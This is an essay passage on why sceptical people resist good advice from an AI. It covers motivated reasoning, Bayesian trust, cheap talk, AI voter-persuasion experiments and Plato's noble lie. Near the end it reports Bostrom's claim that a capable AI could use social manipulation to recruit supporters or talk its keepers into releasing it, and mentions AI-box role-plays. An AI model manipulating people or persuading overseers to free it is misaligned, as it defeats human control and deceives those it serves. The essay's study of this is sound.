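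Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream worked. Others saw a table showing whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public. This table also came in two versions, with the ban appearing to reduce crime in one and increase it in the other. The arithmetic was the same in all four versions.

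When the table was about skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than those who weren't. When it was about guns, people's answers depended on their politics, especially among those who were good with numbers. In that group, people whose politics matched the correct answer were about 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics matched the wrong one. Among people who were worse with numbers, the difference was about 25 points.

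Later evidence has weakened the most striking part of this finding. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with an analysis specified in advance. People again tended to give answers that suited their politics. But there was no good evidence that this tendency increases with skill at numbers, and where skill did matter, it was only among the most skilled. It seems safer to conclude that being good with numbers doesn't protect people from political bias than that it makes the bias worse.

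Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised a deeper objection. Designs like this can't separate the effect of what people want to believe from the effect of what they already believe. An American conservative probably expects a handgun ban to fail, and probably also wants to agree with other conservatives. A table showing that the ban worked conflicts with both. If he rejects the table, the experiment doesn't show which one made him do so.

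The gun result could arise without any loyalty. A man who expects bans to fail glances at the table, and the big number seems to show that the ban worked. This surprises him, so he checks, and if he is good with numbers he discovers that the ban failed. A woman who expects bans to work sees the same big number and has no reason to check it. Everyone checks surprising results more carefully than unsurprising ones, and a scientist who did otherwise would waste a lot of time. Kunda wrote that critics in the 1970s had used this explanation against all the research on motivated reasoning, and her caffeine experiment was one attempt to rule it out.

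The right approach for an AI depends on why people resist. If they resist because of what they already believe, more evidence should gradually move them, especially evidence from sources they trust. If they resist because they would lose friends by agreeing, the AI has to reduce that risk, for example by showing that respected people in their group already agree. Doing so might be honest and effective, but it wouldn't be an argument that the conclusion is true.

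Kahan and colleagues also say that these disputes are rare. Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and when a question hasn't become a sign of loyalty, people generally accept the best evidence. So an AI would do well to give its advice before a question becomes political. This would not help with the sceptics at issue here, many of whom have already taken sides. The AI also couldn't avoid the problem by talking only to one side, since *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* describes liberals and conservatives as similarly motivated to deny science that conflicts with their attitudes.

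### Frightened people

On this view, fear stops argument from persuading people because those who can't bear a conclusion find some way not to believe it. In a 1965 study that Kunda describes, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. But Kunda notes that the smokers may have thought smoking was fairly safe before they read the report.

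Most of the evidence comes from research on fear appeals, which are messages that warn people of a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that frightened people try to avoid the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to get rid of the fear, for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated. So if a doctor tells a patient that his arteries are failing, but not that the operation usually works, the patient may stop listening.

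*Appealing to Fear* (2015), in which Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, supports only part of this. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. They worked better when the message also told people that they could carry out the recommendation and that it would help, as Witte's theory predicts. They also worked better when people had to act only once. But the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

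A truthful warning can be a premise in a sound argument, so these results should encourage the AI. But in most of the studies, researchers frightened people about a danger and then offered them a way to avoid it. A patient who fears an operation more than the disease is different, because he is afraid of the remedy. If he overestimates the risk of the operation, the AI can correct him. If he knows the risk and still can't go through with it, he needs help with his fear, which more statistics are unlikely to provide.

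### Beliefs that absorb the evidence against them

A dogmatic person can hear the evidence, understand it and still keep his belief without contradicting himself. This is possible because a theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, which philosophers of science call auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions must be false, but logic doesn't determine which.

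Suppose a parent is 90% sure that a vaccine causes autism and thinks there is a 60% chance that the scientists running a new trial are honest. She assumes that honest scientists would find the link if it existed and that dishonest ones would always hide it. If the trial finds no link, she can no longer believe both that the link is real and that the scientists are honest. By the rules of probability, her belief in the link should fall from 90% to about 78%, and her belief that the scientists are honest should fall from 60% to about 13%. A second trial by the same people, with a larger sample and the same result, shouldn't change either belief, because she would now expect that result from them whether or not the link exists.

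The parent in this example need not be stupid, or even want the link to be real. The example also shows how an AI might make progress. Suppose she thinks that each team of scientists has a separate 60% chance of being honest. If three teams independently find no link, her belief should fall to about 37%, and after five to about 8%, because it is unlikely that all five are dishonest. But if she makes an assumption that covers every team at once, such as that the drug companies control them all, a hundred trials should lower her belief no more than one would.

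A belief becomes self-sealing when the believer can use an assumption like this to dismiss any evidence against it. The AI then has to argue about the assumption, perhaps with evidence that the parent can check for herself. She may also apply the assumption to the AI, since a drug company could have built it.

The classic story about dogma is that failed predictions can even strengthen it. In 1954, Dorothy Martin, a woman in the Chicago area, predicted a great flood and said that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither came. The psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, who had sent observers into the group, reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that the believers became more convinced and began seeking converts. The book helped make famous Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and look for ways to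 reduce the discomfort.

The story may not be true. The history website Bunk reports that Festinger's papers became available to researchers in early 2025. Kelly (2025) studied the archives for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* and found that Martin recanted, her group dissolved and its attempts to win converts stopped. He also found that the researchers had interfered in the group they were meant to observe. One of them, Henry Riecken, became so important in it that members called him "Brother Henry".

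Not everybody accepts that this overturns the book's argument, according to an article from The Debrief quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025). Dissonance theory also rests on much other research. But the case is no longer good evidence that committed believers respond to refutation by believing harder. If Kelly is right, a few of the most committed believers ever studied gave up their beliefs when the evidence was clear enough.

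### Things people won't trade

Some people resist because of a value rather than a factual belief. A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. Most parents, for example, wouldn't sell a child, however high the offer.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that required their side to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some participants heard a version that added a material benefit, and others heard one in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

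People who did not regard the issue as sacred were generally less hostile to the deal when it included a material benefit, as an economist would expect. Those who did regard it as sacred were angrier about the improved deal than about the original, and more supportive of violence against it. They were less hostile when the other side made a painful symbolic concession, even though it brought them no material gain.

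These deals were hypothetical, and offering a bribe is different from making an argument. But advice often relies on the same kind of reasoning, since the usual case for a policy is that its benefits exceed its costs. If an AI tells a community that moving its ancestral graves would allow a dam that raises incomes by 8%, the figure may be correct, but the community may be furious that anyone calculated it. The AI would do better to ask what the graves mean to people and whether any plan could respect that. If no plan could, the AI again faces Hume's problem of people who don't share its ends, and pointing to a larger gain could do harm.

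### Committed voters in three countries

A presidential election is a good test of this view, because voters have party loyalties, long-held beliefs and fear of the other side. In December 2025, *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues in which AI systems argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the research, says 2,306 Americans took part before the 2024 election. They rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and rely on facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

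*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved Americans by 2–3 points on average. The chatbot that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in the previous two elections. Likely Harris voters shifted towards Trump by less, about 1.5 points according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, although press reports disagree about this figure.

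The shifts in the other two countries were much larger, at about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections, according to the same site. Vargiu and Nai say the effects also reached double figures in Massachusetts, where the researchers tested arguments about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than her supporters, the opposite of what we would expect if motives shut arguments out. This may be partly because supporters had little room to move, since someone who already rates her candidate at 95 can go up by only 5 points. But opponents could have stayed where they were or moved away, and on average they moved towards the candidate. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, likewise found that AI-written messages changed attitudes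 on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons, across experiments with 4,829 people.

The American result partly supports the pessimists. A likely Trump voter who moves 4 points towards Harris is almost certainly still a Trump voter, and only about a third of the effect remained a month later. Identity could explain why the same method changed Americans' choice of president less than it changed Massachusetts residents' views on psychedelic drugs, since few people's identity is tied to their view of psilocybin.

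But prior belief explains this at least as well. By 2024, most Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, and six more minutes added little to what they knew. They had heard far fewer arguments about psychedelics. The Polish result is also hard to explain by identity alone. Polish politics is bitterly divided too, yet supporters of each side moved by about ten points when an AI argued for the other.

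We can also learn only so much about the power of motives from experiments like these. Taber and Lodge's students protected their views partly by choosing which arguments to open. The voters in the *Nature* experiments had already agreed to a conversation, and the researchers chose which candidate the chatbot would defend. A voter can avoid an argument without finding a flaw in it, by closing the window as soon as the chatbot mentions the other candidate.

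## The view that a sceptic is right to discount a superior arguer

A voter may have a good reason to end a conversation with a chatbot, though he may also only be protecting his opinion. The chatbot has learned from far more text than he could ever read, he wouldn't notice a clever mistake in its argument, and he can't verify what its makers want. On the third view, people like him resist because they reason well, and even a public that never made a logical error might refuse good advice from an AI.

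### Which belief to give up

If an AI shows a patient that two premises he accepts entail that he should have the operation, he doesn't have to accept the conclusion. Harman (1984) explains why in *Logic and Reasoning*. A valid argument shows what follows from what, while reasoning is the process of changing one's beliefs, which can mean dropping old ones as well as adding new ones. The argument shows the patient that he can't consistently accept the premises and reject the conclusion, but he still has to decide whether to accept the conclusion or give up a premise. If the conclusion is absurd given his other beliefs, he may do better to give up a premise.

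People often discount arguments from someone who argues better than they do. When a salesman seems to prove that a timeshare will pay for itself, a sensible couple concludes that one of his figures is wrong, even if they can't say which.

Probabilities make the choice more exact. If the patient is 90% sure of each of two premises, he must be at least 80% sure of anything they jointly entail. If he was only 20% sure of the conclusion before, his beliefs were inconsistent. He could fix this by raising his confidence in the conclusion to 80% or by lowering his confidence in each premise to 60%. Longer arguments constrain him less, because being 95% sure of each of ten premises only requires him to be at least 50% sure of the conclusion.

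Dropping a premise just because the conclusion is unpleasant would be motivated reasoning. But the patient may have had evidence against the conclusion before the AI spoke, such as his own cardiologist's opinion. That evidence also counts against any set of premises that entails the conclusion.

Harman adds that someone who finds a conflict in his beliefs may not have the time or ability to work out how best to fix it. In that case he should sometimes live with the contradiction and try to keep it isolated, which is how Harman thinks most people should treat many paradoxes. An AI that can produce a new valid argument every few seconds would often put people in this position.

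### What trust adds to an argument

A sceptic who can't judge the argument at all may still learn something from the fact that the AI made it, though how much depends on how far he trusts the AI.

Suppose the sceptic's prior, the probability he gives the AI's claim before the conversation, is 20%. He thinks there is a probability *h* that the AI argues only for truths. Otherwise, he assumes, it would argue for this claim whether or not it was true. The AI would therefore be certain to argue for the claim if it is true, but would argue for it with probability 1 − *h* if it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 1/(1 − *h*), which is how many times as likely the AI's argument is if the claim is true as if it is false.

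He finds his posterior, the probability he should give the claim afterwards, by multiplying his prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If *h* is 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. If *h* is 0.9, the ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of 71%.

| Trust in the AI before it argues (*h*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim afterwards | Trust in the AI afterwards |
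|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 75% | 4 | 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 10 | 71% | 64% |
| 99% | 100 | 96% | 95% |

A sceptic who thinks the AI is as likely to be honest as not should therefore still think the claim is probably false after hearing the argument. The AI's actual honesty doesn't help him, because he can't observe it and a dishonest AI would also say it was honest.

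The last column shows that the AI also loses trust by arguing for something the sceptic thought unlikely, just as the scientists lost the trust of the parent who believed that a vaccine causes autism. The AI loses trust even when its advice is right, at least until people find out that it was, and repeating the argument doesn't help.

A sceptic may follow an AI's advice without being convinced by its argument. If following the advice would do three times as much good when the AI's claim is true as harm when it is false, it is worth following whenever the claim has more than a 25% chance of being true. A sceptic who puts the chance at 33% should therefore follow it. But this gives a dishonest AI a reason to exaggerate the stakes, so the sceptic has to discount what it says about those too.

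### When more skill means weaker evidence

Most people can judge arguments to some extent, so they also learn something from whether they find the AI's case convincing. Suppose an arguer's case convinces a listener 60% of the time when the claim is true and 10% when it is false. If she initially gives the claim a 20% chance of being true and then finds the case convincing, she should raise that to 60%, since the likelihood ratio is 6.

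A much more skilled arguer might convince her 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false. It is better at arguing for true claims than the previous arguer, but the likelihood ratio has fallen to 1.06, so if it convinces her, she should move from 20% to only 21%. If it doesn't, she should fall to 11%, because it fails twice as often with false claims as with true ones.

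This discounting is a problem for an AI that is right. Greater skill makes its arguments more convincing, but people who know it could argue equally well for the opposite conclusion should give those arguments less weight. How much weight they should give depends on how much more convincing they find the AI's arguments for truths than its arguments for falsehoods. Experiments can test whether people are able to detect an AI's false claims.

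In the Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes facing this problem as a young reader of pseudohistory. He found Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* obviously correct, then the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle only by reading other crackpots, who each seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted each other, since Noah's Flood couldn't have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

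In effect, Alexander had estimated how often a false theory would convince him. If five incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least four of them are false, so a sixth convincing theory should hardly move him. Alexander therefore stopped trying to judge arguments about ancient history and accepted what professors of archaeology believe. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness. He thinks most people should do something similar most of the time, because a skilled talker could otherwise argue them into anything.

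Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and applies this policy only to those that are notorious for deceptive arguments and that he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never adopt it, since only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. If the whole public followed the policy strictly, no argument could correct a mistake that the experts shared, and a very capable AI might be the first to notice such a mistake.

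The policy is also easy to misuse. A patient who ignores the AI because "you can prove anything with arguments", but accepts his neighbour's story about a herbal cure, is not reasoning as Alexander did. If he were, he would discount clever arguments for conclusions he likes just as much. So we can't tell from a single refusal whether someone is being careful or just protecting a belief.

### How one message can drive people apart

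A sceptic who had no trust in the AI stayed at 20% after hearing its argument. The AI does worse with people who think it is trying to mislead them.

Suppose Anna is 60% sure that a claim is true, and thinks the AI takes the right side of such questions 80% of the time. Ben is 40% sure of the claim. He thinks the AI's makers want to deceive people like him, and that it therefore takes the right side only 20% of the time. The AI then tells both of them that the claim is true. Anna should now be 86% sure of it, and Ben 14% sure. The same message has widened the gap between them from 20 points to 72, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

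*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people who follow the rules of probability can change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same data. The paper uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how claims and evidence depend on each other. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) applies the same method to beliefs about climate change.

These results show that two people whose views move apart aren't necessarily irrational. But experiments on political arguments mostly find that both sides shift their views in the same direction, which suggests that few people distrust their sources as much as Ben does. A better argument wouldn't win him over, because he doesn't doubt the AI's ability. He would learn more from evidence about who built the AI and why.

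### How far a sceptic can expect to move

Someone with an agenda can influence even rational people. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out, but must by law report the full result honestly.

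If the prosecutor carried out no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. If he chose a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. But he can do better by choosing one that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

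The judge decides correctly in 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. So a listener can reason perfectly from honest reports and still gain nothing if someone else decides what to investigate. A sceptic may fairly worry about this when an AI chooses which studies to mention.

But the prosecutor can't produce whatever beliefs he likes. The judge ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, which averages out to the 30% she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a rational listener's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is beforehand, must always average out to her prior. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

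A sceptic who is 20% confident in a claim should expect his confidence after talking to the AI to average 20%. This limits how likely he can think it is that the AI will persuade him. Let *q* be the chance, as he sees it, that he will come away 90% sure. Even if he would drop to 0% in every other case, the average would be 0.9*q*, which can't exceed 0.2, so *q* is at most about 22%.

The limit applies to what the sceptic expects, not to what an AI that is right can achieve. Suppose he trusts a test that always supports the claim if it is true, and supports it only one time in 36 if it is false. A positive result would raise his confidence in the claim from 20% to 90%. He gives this a 22% chance, because he thinks the claim is probably false. But if the claim is true, the test will support it every time, for every sceptic who trusts the test. The mathematics therefore doesn't prevent an honest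 AI from convincing everybody, but the AI needs to give people evidence that they trust to come out differently if the claim is false.

The rule can also give someone a reason not to talk to the AI. If a sceptic has watched the AI win over nearly all his friends, whatever it was arguing for, he may think it would probably win him over too. By the rule, he can't reasonably expect this and stay at 20%. He could treat his friends' change of mind as evidence and raise his belief now. But if he thinks the AI would have convinced them of anything, he should conclude that the conversation would move him further than the evidence deserves, and he may be wise to avoid it.

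People often break the rule. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst points out that opinions change in predictable ways as people sort themselves into like-minded groups. For example, a student leaving for a very left-wing university can often guess which way his politics will move. Dorst thinks this may be rational, but in a way the standard theory can't explain. If he is right, the 22% limit may be too strict for people who are unsure how well they judge evidence.

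### Advice from someone who wants something else

Economists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send and the listener can't verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a well-informed sender who talks to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. If the two want somewhat different things, the sender can credibly report only a range that contains the true value.

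Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for economics students at MIT, gives formulas that we can apply to an invented patient. If he knew all the facts, he would choose to exercise for between 0 and 100 minutes a day, with every value equally likely. His adviser knows this number, but she cares more about his health than he does and always wants him to do 10 minutes more. If he believed whatever number she gave, she would add 10 to it. He knows this and would subtract 10, so she would add more. She can credibly tell him only whether his number is above or below 30. If she says it is below, he exercises for 15 minutes, and if she says it is above, he exercises for 65.

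If they disagreed by only one minute, she could divide the scale into as many as seven ranges, but if they disagreed by 25 minutes or more, he would learn nothing from what she said. Wolitzky notes that talk also conveys nothing if the sender wants the same action whatever the facts are. Many sceptics suspect that an AI wants them to comply whatever the facts are.

The AI considered here wants people to comply only when its advice is good, but in the model its credibility depends on what the listener believes about its aims. An AI that openly puts health above comfort would also lose some credibility with a patient who doesn't, even if he thought it perfectly benevolent.

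Wolitzky also describes ways a biased adviser can say something useful. A shopkeeper who wants to sell one of two products, and doesn't care which, can truthfully say which is better because she gains nothing by lying. In his example, her advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also makes the customer better off. So a patient who suspects that a hospital profits from every operation might still believe what it says about which of two equally profitable operations is safer.

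Listeners can also consult several advisers. Suppose two advisers both know the truth, and the listener can respond to any disagreement between them by doing something they both dislike. Each then has a reason to tell the truth as long as the other does. A sceptic could question AIs from rival companies in the same way. This would work less well if the AIs had learned the same mistakes from the same text, or had the same aim in persuading him.

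### Why honest reasoners should agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a theorem that seems to leave little room for sceptics. If two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two people have quite different evidence and don't explain it to each other.

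Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias nobody knows. Two people each toss it once, and one gets heads and the other tails. The one who got heads now thinks the chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3, and the one who got tails thinks it is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may have to exchange several rounds of revised numbers, but they will end up agreeing.

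Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that the conversation needn't be absurdly long, because the number of messages required depends on how closely and how reliably the two people want to agree, but not on how much they know. It also shows that such a conversation would be strange. If Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, although she has only told him a number. If an AI and the public met Aumann's conditions, the AI could announce its conclusions without arguing for them.

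An AI and a sceptic don't meet the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) calls the assumption of shared priors clearly too strong for AIs and humans, since we can't expect an AI to start with the same priors as every person on every task. Aumann says that two people who tell each other their posteriors make them common knowledge if they trust each other, but a sceptic doesn't trust the AI. People who respect each other's intelligence may also suspect each other of systematic bias, and a sceptic could suspect an AI of it because of how its makers trained it.

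Still, as Aaronson points out, if a different kindergarten teacher or different genes would have given the sceptic the opposite prior, it isn't obvious why he should prefer the one he has. This is a good reason for him to hold his starting opinion less firmly, but not to adopt the AI's, since its training is also an accident from his point of view.

### Claims the sceptic can check

Most of these problems become much smaller if the sceptic can check what the AI tells him. If it says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, he can do the multiplication himself. Finding those two numbers would have been harder, but he can confirm that they are right without trusting the AI or being as clever as it is. More skill wouldn't help a dishonest AI here, because a wrong pair of numbers wouldn't multiply to 8,051.

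*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a theory from 1981 in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Silence can then be informative. If hospitals can hide their survival rates but not falsify them, patients may assume that any hospital hiding its rate has a bad one. The best hospitals then publish, which makes the rest look worse, so the next best publish too. An AI could similarly invite sceptics to ask for any fact that might count against its advice, but this works only if they know what to ask for.

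Computer scientists have gone further with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The usual illustration involves a colour-blind man with two balls that look identical to him. His friend says one is red and the other green. The man puts both balls behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. His friend has to say whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the balls differ in colour, but otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is one in 1,024.

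A man who gave her claim a 20% chance beforehand should be 99.6% sure after ten correct answers. Her cleverness or dishonesty doesn't matter, because she can't see the coin. This kind of trusted test could convince every sceptic of a true claim, but it only works for some questions. Nobody knows how to design one for whether a policy is fair, or whether ten more years of clinics are worth having. Even a mathematical proof about a medical trial would depend on data that somebody had to collect.

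For many practical claims, sceptics could instead look at the AI's track record. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is a reliable forecaster, right 90% of the time, and otherwise expects it to be right half the time. If the AI gets ten independent forecasts right, she should become about 98% sure that it is reliable. If it gets nine right and one wrong, she should be about 81% sure.

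A track record is better evidence of ability than of honesty. An AI that planned to deceive people only once, on something important, would have the same record as an honest one until then, just as a swindler may pay his first investors on time. The record is the strongest evidence of honesty if the AI couldn't tell which answers people would check, and if it had as much to gain from lying in the past as it does now. It also helps if people have seen the AI argue against its makers' interests, or tell its own side that an argument is wrong, because an AI arguing for a fixed conclusion would be less likely to do so.

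Sceptics could also check a random sample of the AI's claims. If 20 of the 100 claims in its case are false, checking ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. But if only one is false, ten checks have a 10% chance of finding it, and the conclusion may rest on that claim. Sceptics would therefore do better to check the claims on which the conclusion depends most.

### Does argument favour the side that is right?

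Alexander defends argument in another Slate Star Codex essay, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He calls violence, emotional appeals and slick documentaries symmetric weapons because they work about as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. A tobacco company can hire a film-maker as good as a health agency's. Logical debate is asymmetric, since under good conditions people who are right can present stronger evidence. Anyone who relies only on symmetric weapons wins by luck or by having more resources.

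This is compatible with his advice to ignore clever arguments, though the two may seem to conflict. Argument is asymmetric to the extent that listeners find true claims more convincing than false ones, which the likelihood ratio measures. In the earlier example, argument favoured the truth by six to one with the weaker arguer and hardly at all with the stronger one. Truth's advantage therefore comes partly from the listeners' ability to tell true claims from false ones, and an AI could destroy that advantage by becoming too skilled an arguer for them.

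Alexander sets demanding conditions for a productive debate. Two people must choose to talk directly, respect each other, accept that they might be wrong, and keep to the subject, with no audience to reward clever insults. A private conversation with a patient chatbot could meet most of these conditions better than an argument at a family dinner. But a chatbot whose makers have instructed it to defend a fixed position can't be open to changing its mind, and a sceptic who knows this has little reason to treat the conversation as a shared search for the truth.

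Alexander says that even good debate works slowly and wins only partial victories. He says no single conversation has ever changed his mind. He compares the process to psychotherapy, in which a patient who is sure that everyone hates her may agree to ask her boyfriend whether he does, after first predicting his answer. After months of such tests, she may begin to doubt her belief. The therapist also has to be ready to find that she was right.

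After reading *The Secret of Our Success*, a book about how culture evolves, Alexander considered in a later essay, carried by Play Podcasts, whether the asymmetry might sometimes favour the wrong side. Some traditions work although nobody who follows them can explain why. People who prepare bitter cassava by a long traditional method, for example, may not know that it removes cyanide, and could lose a debate with someone who proposed a quicker way. A sceptic who kept to such a custom against a better arguer would be right, though he couldn't show it. An AI that knew the chemistry could explain the custom to him, but he couldn't tell it from an AI that had invented a plausible reason to abandon the custom.

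## The view that a capable AI would succeed by means other than logic

A sceptic who can't tell a sound argument from a clever fake may still take good advice because he likes the person who gives it, or because a story moved him. The fourth view is that a capable AI would persuade people in ways like these. Its supporters can agree that motives and distrust make people resist arguments, because they think other kinds of influence still work on the same people.

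### The orator and the doctor

This idea is about 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), the rhetoric teacher Gorgias tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see a patient who refused medicine or surgery. When the doctor couldn't persuade the patient, Gorgias did, using nothing but rhetoric. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician, the orator would win.

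Gorgias is advertising his own trade, so his word is weak evidence. But his story closely matches the case at issue, since the treatment was presumably right, the doctor's reasons had failed and nobody forced the patient. Socrates objects that the orator in the assembly knows nothing about medicine, can convince only people who know nothing about it either, and gives them belief without knowledge. He later says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before children over which foods are healthy, the doctor would starve.

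The AI considered here is both doctor and orator, so Socrates couldn't accuse it of ignorance about medicine. He could still say that a patient it charms into agreeing to an operation has a true belief for a reason that would have supported a false one equally well. Someone else with charm may later change the patient's mind.

### Listeners who have to be willing

Plato's Socrates usually tries to change people by argument. He asks them questions until they see that their beliefs contradict each other, and hopes that the shock will make them live differently. Klosko (1986), in *Rational Persuasion in Plato's Political Theory*, works out what this method demands of the other person. He must be willing to answer questions, say what he really thinks, follow basic logic, approach Socrates without hostility or suspicion, and care enough about consistency to change his life when he finds that he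 lacks it. Klosko treats the case of Alcibiades, a confident young Athenian who crumbles under questioning in one dialogue, as the method's most striking success. But he thinks people rarely meet all the conditions, and sceptics who distrust the AI fail at least one of them because they approach it with suspicion.

Plato's *Republic* opens with a joke about the limits of persuasion. Polemarchus and his friends stop Socrates on the road and tell him he must prove stronger than they are or stay. Socrates suggests that he might persuade them to let him go. Polemarchus asks whether Socrates could persuade people who refuse to listen, and Glaucon, Socrates' companion, admits that he couldn't.

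Later in the dialogue, Socrates imagines people who have spent their lives chained in a cave, watching shadows. One of them escapes, sees the world outside and comes back. As Rowett (2015) recounts in *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*, the others ridicule him, then kill him for trying to free them.

Socrates relies on more than argument to hold his ideal city together. In Book 3 of the *Republic*, he looks for a single falsehood, now known as the noble lie, that the whole city will believe, including its rulers if possible. The citizens are to believe that the earth is their mother, and that while they grew underground a god put different metals into their souls that determine the work they are fit for. *The Noble Lie* (2007), a scholarly chapter, reports the explanation that the lie is noble because of its civic purpose.

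Rowett argues that Plato's story of the metals prevents rulers from giving out positions according to birth or wealth. On her reading, the metals stand for abilities that people show by the end of an education that everyone receives. She disagrees with the many readers who think Plato wanted to trick people into accepting unequal places in society. The Greek word for "lie" can also mean a fiction, and citizens who go on to study philosophy discover that the story was a metaphor for something true.

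An AI could honestly use a story of the kind Rowett describes if it told people it was a story and could give the reasons behind it to anyone who asked. On the usual reading, however, Socrates plans to deceive people for their own good. An AI that did this would risk losing all its credibility the first time somebody found out.

### Argument, character and emotion

Aristotle thought, in *Rhetoric*, that true and just things naturally tend to win, so if judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side have themselves to blame. But he also thought that some people cannot be taught, and that even the most exact knowledge won't easily convince them. With such an audience, he advised speakers to argue from ideas that everybody already holds.

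According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, Aristotle thought a speech could persuade through the character of the speaker, the emotional state of the listener, or the argument itself. A good speech may use all three. If a doctor shows her patient a scan of his blocked artery and he feels afraid, his fear fits the facts, and he may understand his situation better than when he had only heard a percentage. But she could frighten him just as well with a picture of someone else's artery, which is why Scott Alexander counted emotional appeals among the "symmetric weapons", those that work as well for false claims as for true ones.

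### Claims of superhuman persuasion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view its best-known modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" a very capable AI might have. He suggests that the AI could use it to recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it or persuade governments to adopt a policy. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Some people also cite role-plays in which a person pretending to be a confined AI talked another person into letting it out. But these involved no actual AI and only a handful of volunteers, who mostly kept the conversations secret.

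In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people. He thinks humans evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, so there may be a limit to how far anyone can persuade them. In the experiments available to him, AI was about as persuasive as humans. Hackenburg and colleagues later tested an AI against champion debaters. It seems to have won by saying more, which doesn't support the idea that there is secret wording nobody can resist.

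In online discussions of superhuman persuasion in 2026, some writers on AI argued that most persuasion just shows people that an action is in their interests, which is easiest when it really is. They expect a very capable AI to be extraordinarily good at finding such actions. Their favourite example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s, a post with little formal power. Johnson built his influence by learning what each senator wanted and arranging swaps, such as trades of committee seats, that left them better off. Many senators made these deals even though they disliked or distrusted him.

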